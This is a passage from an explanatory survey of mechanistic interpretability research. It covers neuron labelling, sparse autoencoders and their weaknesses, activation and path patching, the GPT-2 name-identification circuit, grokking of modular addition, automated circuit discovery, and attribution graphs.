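They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in three ways. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the label "sport" would separate tennis reports from random text even if the neuron responded only to tennis. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Finally, they used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Like a generated picture for an image unit, such a text confirms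 one thing that activates the neuron but could miss others.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated label based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

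Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This helps circuit analysis, because a researcher may be able to describe a neuron's effect on later layers simply, even when its inputs seem unrelated. But someone who sees that a neuron that responds to both passwords and the Bible is active still can't tell from that alone which of the two the text was about.

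### Larger models use a smaller share of more neurons

Nanda is also concerned, Hindustan Times reports, that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The concern is valid because separate labels for two neurons don't necessarily reveal what a later layer computes from the pair.

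The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% is 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Cammarata answers that each neuron a researcher understands makes its neighbours easier to understand, and that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He therefore thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to isolate one aspect of it, such as deception, though he calls his most optimistic conclusions highly speculative.

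Evidence on how many neurons a model needs at a time is mixed. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer is divided into many separate blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. For each token, they kept only the strongest activations, 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (about 7.8%), and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If the model's predictions depend mainly on the strongest activations, the clutter among the weak ones matters less.

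That result came from one model. inneratom-ai, a group posting under that name on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed for each token still rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the three other families of dense models, which don't divide their layers into experts:

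| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share fits Cammarata's claim that neurons become narrower as models grow. The rising number means that a full account of how a model handles one token still gets longer, even if every neuron has a clear meaning. Neither figure measures how many neurons have a clear meaning, so the experiment is not enough to support the study's title, *LLMs are not already clean*. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

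The group also found that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sent only chemistry texts to an expert, each neuron in it would seem to specialise in chemistry, even though the router had done the sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective on the tokens the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program grouped the tokens instead. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. It also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

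### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether superposition or recursive generalisation explains neurons that respond to several things by changing how often two objects occur together. They could train some copies of a network on images in which two dissimilar objects, say teapots and zebras, never appear together, and other copies on images in which they often do. Superposition predicts that the two objects will share neurons more often in the first group, where sharing causes no interference. If sharing depends on similarity instead, teapots and zebras should rarely share a neuron in either group, while cats and pointed cars should share one in both. Counting neurons with one main meaning will not settle the dispute, since both explanations predict that some neurons respond to several things.

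Superposition also predicts that a network with fewer neurons will have more unrelated combinations, while recursive generalisation predicts broader but still coherent ones. Cammarata reports broader, coherent combinations in InceptionV1, but people who don't know the hypothesis would need to judge the neurons. They should also judge decoys made by mixing the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons. If they find "one main meaning" in the decoys nearly as often as in real neurons, Nanda is right that the standard is too loose.

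Researchers could test 4e:55 with drawings, as Olah and colleagues did with curve detectors, using plain V shapes with no cat or car in them. They could also edit photographs of cats and cars to round off the point of the V while leaving the fur, eyes and headlights unchanged. A V-shape detector should respond strongly to the drawings and much less to the edited photographs. If the neuron instead responds to a round-faced cat and does not respond to the drawings, the V shape was a coincidence.

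## Sparse autoencoders as a substitute for neurons

Neurons that respond to several things make circuits hard to read, so since 2023 many researchers have studied the features of sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained separately from the model, that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list.

### Encoding, decoding and the penalty

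1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record one layer's activations at each token as a vector x.
2. Encode the vector as f = ReLU(Wx + b). Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and there are often 16 to 64 times as many entries in f as in x.
3. Decode it as x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of the active features' directions plus a constant vector.
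4. Adjust W, b, D and c to lower the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the features' activations, weighted by λ.

The three directions from the last section, d₁, d₂ and d₃, show why the penalty is needed. They are 120° apart and add up to zero, so the vector x = (1, 0) equals both d₁ and 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature. Training also keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving an activation and doubling the direction's length.

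As a side effect, the penalty shrinks activations. If only d₁ is active, with activation z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero.

Researchers label features much as they label neurons. One language model writes the descriptions and another tests them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the second model read 100 new passages, half of which activated a given feature, and had to decide which ones did.

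A good label shows what activates a feature but not what the feature does. To test its effect, a researcher changes the model's activations while it runs:

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

This sets feature i to the value v. Setting v to 0 removes the feature, and a large v strengthens it. Barez and colleagues list three things to check: whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else.

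### From a 512-neuron layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's researchers first tried the method on a very small language model. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that one of the model's neurons was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposed the model's single layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, some with much narrower meanings, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

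It was unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model that people used in practice. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. There were features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Turning features up changed the model's behaviour in ways that broadly fitted their labels.

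*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to the network where circuit analysis began. Its evidence for additional curve detectors is fairly strong, because it used the same kind of drawn curves as the earlier work on neurons and sampled photographs from the whole range of activation. It also examined neuron 359 in module 3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split this neuron mainly into three features: a detector for each orientation and another double-curve detector. With a larger λ, the double-curve feature became weaker and the other two became stronger.

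The study treats the remaining double-curve feature as a probable failure of the autoencoder. This is plausible, but the experiment also shows that the list of features depends on λ, which the researcher chooses. The study is described in its own text as a "very early report", and it gives examples without measuring how often the method succeeds. The autoencoder for module 3b was trained on only one of the module's branches. A later experiment on the whole module found that even the feature most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of its positive weights there, so an autoencoder trained on one branch represents the features incompletely.

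### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers usually measure reconstruction by explained variance. It is 100% if x̂ always equals x, and 0% if x̂ is no better than always guessing the average activation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on GPT-2. A TopK autoencoder with 64 active features explained 89.2% of the variance, and allowing 80 raised this only to 90.2%.

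No feature describes the missing tenth, which could contain something important. When researchers edit a feature, they often add the missing part back so that the reconstruction error doesn't disturb the model. The model still relies partly on activity that the feature list doesn't explain.

They can also replace x with x̂ and measure how much worse the model's predictions become, usually relative to the damage from replacing x with zeros. If zeros raise the prediction error by 8 and the reconstruction raises it by 0.4, the reconstruction does only 5% as much damage, but an increase of 0.4 could still be a serious loss of ability.

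Dead features are an easier problem to solve. If a feature's bias is so low that it never activates on any input, its gradient is always zero and ordinary training can't revive it. Barez and colleagues report that dead features can make up 10–50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder. Training methods now restart dead features or give them a separate task, such as reconstructing what the active features missed. In the fully trained autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested, only 0.1% of features were dead, defined as active on fewer than one token in a million.

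### Features that split and features that go silent

An autoencoder with a longer list often divides a broad feature into narrower ones, so a feature for mathematics might become separate features for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Splitting is fairly harmless if a researcher finds all the pieces, but it makes the number of features depend partly on the length of the list.

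Absorption is worse because a feature can have gaps that its label doesn't reveal. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S". It was active on most of them but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions s and t at right angles, each of length 1, and the model's activation for the word "short" is s + t. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along s + t would reconstruct the word just as perfectly with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and keeping the "starts with S" feature inactive on that word. In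 a small artificial experiment, Chanin and colleagues found absorption when one feature occurred only alongside another, but not when features occurred independently.

They then checked that the merged direction affected the model's output. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the general feature, so it added about as much of that direction as the general feature would. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. Removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" part out of its direction.

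Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in autoencoders with longer lists of features and fewer features active at once. They measured it by comparing features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. No feature detected first letters as well as the probe did. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only those where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly replaces it.

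The test also relies on removing features, which doesn't work for this task in the model's later layers. *SAEBench* (2025) compares directions instead, so researchers can apply the test in any layer. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

### Different features from different random seeds

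An autoencoder's features depend partly on the random numbers that set its initial weights, whereas a trained model's neurons are the same for everyone who studies them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders whose training differed only in these numbers. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both its encoder and decoder weights. Only 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders had about 131,000 features. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

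Many of the unmatched features had good labels. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the nearest feature in another run responded to something unrelated. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder could easily have missed the country-name feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and compared only the decoding directions, which is a looser test. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended heavily on the design:

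| Design | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The original ReLU design was the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. More training made TopK more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

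However, removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones did. This held even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features, to make up for their being active less often. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Unstable features from different runs may also be different descriptions of the same space. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no feature counts as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs spanned similar spaces, and they reproduced the effect with artificial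 data. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

### Whether the features belong to the model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, the feature labels scored about as well as those for the trained models. If features describe what a model has learned, the random models should have produced worse ones.

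One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve it. A feature for a particular word would be easy to label accurately even if the network did nothing useful with the word. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not capture. In trained models, but not in random ones, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as we would expect if they were becoming more abstract. Trained and random models also differed in stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared.

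Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the researcher knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as features in real models do. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and TopK recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the common directions, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a rare feature.

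When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs still found almost none. The data therefore contained enough information to identify the features, and recovery depended on the method. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

For real activations, where nobody knows the right answer, Korznikov and colleagues built deliberately constrained autoencoders. In one version, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a causal test of whether changing features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French, it scored 0.73, against 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders.

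This comparison is less damning than it sounds, because training can still change a direction substantially while leaving it close to its starting point. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have one of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell from 85% to 58% in one design, and the causal score in another fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. The fixed version was still as good at classifying texts by a single feature. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will match a topic by chance. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

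Paulo and Belrose defend the method as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses. The evidence fits this view. The experiment on "short" shows that the model uses the "starts with S" direction, and the penalty explains why the autoencoder assigned part of that direction to a feature for one word.

Some researchers are trying to remove the ambiguity by changing the model as well. Barez and colleagues describe work that trains a language model further so that its activations fit an autoencoder whose directions are kept close to right angles to each other. Each activation then has only one description in terms of the features, but that description may not hold for the original model.

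## Finding circuits in language models by changing activations

Even a good list of features doesn't show how a model turns them into an answer. Researchers could work out much of this from the weights in InceptionV1, but they can work out less from a transformer's weights. A convolutional weight always connects the same relative positions, while the positions an attention head connects depend on the input. The same head may copy the third word of one sentence and the tenth word of another.

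There are also many more possible connections, because the residual stream links every component to every later one. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections among them, treating a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. Most of these connections probably matter little for any one sentence. To find the ones that do matter, researchers run the model, change some of its activations partway through and see how the output changes.

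### Ablation

The simplest change is to remove a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets its output to 0, but later components may depend on its usual value. Suppose a head's output always lies between 9 and 11, and a later neuron computes ReLU(output − 8), so its activation is between 1 and 3. Setting the head's output to 0 switches the neuron off, which no real text would do. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 10, so the neuron stays at 2 and the model loses only the information in the output's variation.

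The choice of texts to average over also matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences in which one name appears twice. They took their averages from similar sentences with three different names, because averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. A third option is to use the component's activation on one other prompt. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer this, partly because even an average may be a value that no actual text produces.

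### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one important respect. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The logit difference here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

1. Run the clean prompt and save every activation. Say the logit difference is 4.0.
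2. Run the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −2.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with its saved clean activation. The logit difference is now 1.0.

The share of the gap that this head restores is:

(1.0 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 3 / 6 = 0.5

Repeating the third step for every head shows which heads carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts. It can't reveal components that do the same thing on both. For example, both prompts call for a name, so restoring the activation of a head that only detects that a name should come next would change nothing.

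Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run, and the results may differ. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". Copying either head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, so both heads look important. Corrupting just one head in the clean run changes nothing because the other still works, so neither looks important. If the model needs both heads, restoring just one doesn't bring back the answer, but corrupting just one removes it.

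### Path patching

Patching a head measures its total effect, including its effect through later components. Suppose head A raises the logit difference by 1 directly, and also activates head B, which raises it by another 2. Corrupting A lowers the logit difference by 3 but doesn't show that most of the effect passes through B. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate the routes:

1. Run the original prompt and an altered one, saving the activations from both.
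2. Run the original prompt again with A's output from the altered prompt, holding every other head at its original activation.
3. Save the input that the receiving component would now get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only that input and letting everything after it respond.

The logit difference falls by 2 if the receiving component is B and by 1 if it is the final residual stream. In Wang and colleagues' version, the MLP outputs can still change in step 2, so a "direct" path from one head to another may pass through MLPs.

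### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues used these methods to study indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain the gap, since it is harder for the correct name to rank first among all tokens than to rank above one other name.

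A person could solve the task by finding the names, ruling out the one that appears twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads in seven classes do roughly this:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
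| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

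The researchers worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to the final residual stream to identify the name movers, which gave the correct name 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, they multiplied the vectors for many names by each head's weights. The original name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

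Patching the name movers' queries then led to the S-inhibition heads, which pass on two signals: which name is repeated, and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues reversed the signals separately and found that this formula fitted the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and t is defined the same way for the name signal. With both signals correct, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value is 3.55. Reversing only the position signal gives −1.32 (measured −0.99), so the model scores the wrong name higher even though the signal about which name is repeated is still correct.

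When the team removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. Four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, while the others behave in various ways. One negative name mover even began to contribute to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, made the model robust to missing parts, but they didn't test this. An investigator who removes a component and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the component was doing nothing.

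The circuit also suggested a way to confuse the model. If the model rules out repeated names, mentioning Mary twice should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding another mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. These results support the account, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

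Their account leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's average logit difference, but that test left the MLPs in place.

### Induction heads

Induction heads continue patterns that have already appeared in the prompt. Conmy and colleagues give the example "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which the model should continue with "ley". If we treat "Durs" and "ley" as single tokens, the mechanism works like this:

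1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", an induction head looks for a position whose previous token was also "Durs" and finds "ley".
3. It copies "ley" to the current position and raises its logit.

To test for induction heads, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the second half well only by using the first. Wang and colleagues did this with 100 random tokens and confirmed that two of the circuit's four induction heads attend to the right position and raise the correct token's logit. The other two had less clear attention patterns.

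When GPT-2 small picks a name, however, these heads matter because their output indicates where "John" first appeared, not because it predicts the next word. The label "induction head" accurately describes what the heads do on repeated text, but an investigator would not have learned about this other role from the label.

### An addition network explained in full

Nanda, Chan and colleagues explained a much smaller transformer more completely in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually solved nearly all the others.

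It does this by turning numbers into angles. With w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, the algorithm for inputs a and b is:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb.
2. The attention heads and MLP combine them into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct.
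4. The network adds up the results for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would leave some wrong answers nearly tied with the right one. At k = 14, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so for 55 + 71 modulo 113, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer 21, eight steps away, scores 0.998. The other four frequencies separate them. If all five counted equally, 13 would score 5 and 21 would score about 1.4.

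Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the weights and activations and then tested whether the network depended on them. Removing any one of the five from the logits greatly increased the prediction error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas based on the algorithm raised the error by only 3% and didn't change accuracy. The explanation is slightly approximate, because the five waves account for only 95% of the variation in the logits.

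Knowing the algorithm also let the team track how it developed. The network first memorised the training pairs. The addition circuit then formed gradually, over about 8,000 passes through the training data, while the error on new pairs stayed high. That error dropped only later, as the network discarded its memorised answers. For most of this time, the researchers could not have detected the circuit from test results alone, but they could measure it only because they had already studied the finished network.

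Other networks may learn addition differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that transformers use one of two algorithms for addition, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza".

### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues consider it intractable for now to explain a language model on all its inputs, so researchers study one task at a time. They choose prompts and a measure of success, decide what to count as a component, and patch until only the necessary connections remain. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery):

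1. Start at the output with every connection in place.
2. Replace the activation passing along one connection with its value from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence, which is how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the full model.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Test the remaining connections in the same way, moving back towards the input.

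With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC deletes a connection if doing so raises the divergence from 0.100 to 0.104 but keeps it if the divergence would reach 0.130. Small increases can accumulate, so 30 deletions that each add 0.004 would together raise the divergence by 0.12.

For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next number should be above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering the complete circuits for this task and for picking names. For names, however, Conmy and colleagues say only that all the heads in their example circuit belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, not that ACDC found all 26 heads in it. They also report that the results depend heavily on the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which ACDC tested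 the connections.

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for each connection it tests. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a clean activation with a corrupted one. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which shows how the measure of success would respond to a tiny change in the clean activation. For vectors, it multiplies entry by entry and adds the results. The method needs only a clean run, a corrupted run and one gradient calculation for each batch of prompts, but the estimate can be wrong when the change is large. Suppose the measure is ReLU(a), and a is −1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is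 (3 − (−1)) × 0 = 0.

The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages gradients from several points between the two prompts. The gradients at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.75, so the estimate is 4 × 0.75 = 3. Using four points takes about four times as many gradient calculations, but this is still far fewer than thousands of runs.

Khadka compared both approaches with a learning agent, a program that practised deleting connections on 12 tasks and then applied what it had learned to new ones. Each method had to keep a score of at least 0.9, where 1 means the same predictions as the full model and 0 means the same as with every connection cut:

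| Task | ACDC: connections kept | ACDC: model runs | EAP-IG: connections kept | Agent: connections kept | Agent: model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right name | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Greater number | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 | 2,422 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 9,782 | 2,000 | 700 | 2,494 |

EAP-IG needs no further model runs after it has scored the connections. It does well when a few connections account for most of the model's behaviour on a task, but needs many more connections on other tasks. Khadka notes that its scores correlate only weakly with the true effects. ACDC usually finds the smallest circuit, though it never scored above 0.72 on a task about capital cities.

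The agent's totals leave out about 600,000 runs of training and, for new tasks such as the last two in the table, around 40,000 runs of extra training, which is more than ACDC needs to search from scratch. The agent also starts from 3,000 connections that EAP-IG has already selected. The experiment shows that a program can learn a search procedure that carries over to new tasks, but so far the procedure doesn't save computing time. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small required around 16,000 candidate connections, even though the mechanism can be described in three steps.

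A language model agent that appears to find a known circuit may instead be reproducing what it memorised about it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5, when asked, described the name-picking circuit, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads, although it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

Even a successful search produces only a list of connections. A person or another program still has to work out what the components do.

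### Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested the manual methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. They studied how it chooses a letter from A to D to answer multiple-choice questions. The version with 70 billion weights chose the correct letter 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion weights was right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, so the researchers couldn't have studied this ability there.

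The methods for locating components worked well. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the researchers could calculate each one's direct contribution to the logits without a separate run for each. Together, 32 of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. Copying the activations of these 45 components from one question into a run on another made the model give the first question's answer most of the time.

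Some of the heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. They depend on earlier heads, which move information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. The researchers traced only part of this earlier circuit and didn't study how the model identifies the correct answer.

The researchers were less able to explain how the copying heads identify the right letter. They could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective on ordinary questions, and guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the reduced version should also work with other labels. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, however, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to use both an item's place in the list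 and something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers learned little from a test with the labels 1 to 4, because Chinchilla did badly with numbers.

In one puzzling patching result, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, perhaps because later components compensated for the change, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues wrote the copying heads' behaviour as a short program, but warn that its variable names are only approximately right. They don't expect it to predict what the heads would do with unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

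## Attribution graphs and the cost of tracing large models

An attention head or an MLP layer does many unrelated jobs, so knowing that it matters for an answer explains only part of how the model reached that answer. An attribution graph works with features, which are much smaller parts. It is a diagram, made for one prompt, that shows which features raised or lowered which others and how they affected the next token. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

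### Replacing the MLP layers

The features in these graphs come from a transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and learns to predict its output using a few active features. The transcoder can therefore replace the MLP's calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only shows which features are present at one point in the model, not how the next MLP changes them.

Replacing MLPs with transcoders makes it easier to measure how much one feature affects another. In an ordinary MLP, the effect of one input depends on the others. If a neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), raising x from 0 to 1 adds 1 when y is 1 and nothing when y is 0. With transcoders, if attention stays fixed, the path from one feature's output to a later feature's input involves only additions and multiplications.

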